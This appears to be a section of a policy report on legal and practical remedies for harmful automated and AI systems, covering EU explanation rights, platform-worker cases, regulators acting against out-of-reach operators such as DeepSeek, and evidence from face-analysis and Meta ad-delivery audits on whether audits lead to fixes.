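### Explanations for individuals and workers

A person who has lost a loan or a job can't wait two years for the Commission. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by automated means. Companies normally have a month to answer.

The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach that result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but the company might satisfy the rule by telling her how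 much the outcome would have changed if her personal data had been different.

If the company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. This helps with the bouncer problem, where a customer alone can't tell whether an explanation is true, because the authority can check it against the company's records. Customers can also pool their explanations and look for pairs that contradict each other.

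The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A refused loan would normally qualify, but a chatbot's refusal to answer a question probably wouldn't.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right for people to get an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make decisions about them, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. It covers decisions in which a person also took part, which often fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, with an original start date of 2 August 2026, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. Since it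 depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, claimants may be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola have used the GDPR in court. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had dismissed several drivers for alleged fraud by largely automated means, and that its staff had played little more than a symbolic part. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions and Ola to disclose how it used scores, including one for the probability of fraud, in managing drivers. The court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the information altogether. But in October 2023, a Dutch court found that Uber had not fully complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

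The EU's Platform Work Directive gives such workers more specific rights. A person must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to answer. Workers' representatives can also bring in an expert of their choice to examine the algorithms, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. Letting workers choose an auditor whom the company pays removes the main conflict of interest in company-commissioned audits.

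EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, workers generally can't enforce these new rights against a private company yet, but they can still use the GDPR.

### When the operator is out of reach

When an operator has no office that a court can send a penalty to, authorities can act on the companies that connect it to its users.

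When Italy's data protection authority asked how DeepSeek's chatbot handled personal data, the two Chinese companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which made it harder for new users to install. But the order did not remove the app from anyone's phone, and it had no effect on the model's published weights, which other companies could still host.

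Italy's earlier ban on ChatGPT gives some idea of how people respond to a ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. The ban still affected OpenAI because it wanted European customers. The company added privacy notices and an age check, and ChatGPT returned to Italy after about four weeks.

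Regulators also had some influence over DeepSeek. Italy's competition authority investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and closed the case around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. A company that ignores an order to stop may therefore still agree to an inexpensive change.

A government can also refuse to buy or use a product, which requires no cooperation from the operator. In July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek's services from public administration, but its cyber security agency exempted open-source models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. That exemption makes sense if the worry is data going to China, but not if it is insecure code or a hidden trigger. An auditor should therefore say which versions of a system have the fault, so that a ban can cover exactly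 those versions.

The main remedy against a hidden influence campaign or an intruder is to publicly name the operator. This doesn't compel anyone to act, but platforms can close the operator's accounts, hosting companies can cut off its servers and governments can impose sanctions. The operator can still open new accounts. A wrong attribution is also much harder to undo than a wrong bug report, so the auditor should publish the evidence for each link between the text, the accounts and the state.

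### How often audits change a system

The best-known evidence comes from face analysis software. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' products could tell men from women in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results before publishing them in early 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

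| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it. They did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, and this suggests that publicity helped. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also reused the photographs from the first, and a company could have improved more on those than on other faces.

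An auditor who plans a re-test can avoid both problems by holding back some test cases and testing a few companies without naming them. Suppose a named company's error rate falls from 30% to 10% and an unnamed one's falls from 30% to 22%. Assuming both would have improved equally without publication, the best estimate of its effect is 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points. Customers of an unnamed company go on using a faulty product without knowing it. The auditor could reduce this harm by telling every company its results privately and delaying only the publication of some names.

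Facebook's advertising took much longer to change. ProPublica showed in 2016 that advertisers could exclude people from housing ads by race. Facebook promised improvements, but when ProPublica tried again a year later, it still approved discriminatory ads, mostly within minutes. Academic audits then found that the delivery algorithm skewed the audience even when the advertiser excluded nobody. In 2022, Meta agreed to change the algorithm to settle a US Justice Department case, and the next year it introduced a system that adjusts who sees housing ads.

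*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Korolova and colleagues, 2025) tested the new system with real ads. The system reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget showed the ad to fewer people. The settlement allowed this because it counted how often an ad appeared instead of how many people saw it. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and twice to each of 50 women would count as balanced under that measure, although it reached twice as many men. The researchers also tested an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense was avoidable.

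Nobody knows what share of audits leads to a change, because few auditors go back to check and the successful cases attract the most attention. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. In the cases here, companies acted fastest when the fault was narrow and they could fix it without giving up revenue, for example by blocking a prompt or retraining a face classifier. Changing who sees advertisements, or which sellers may trade, affects how a company makes money, and it took years of repeated testing and legal action to get even a partial remedy.
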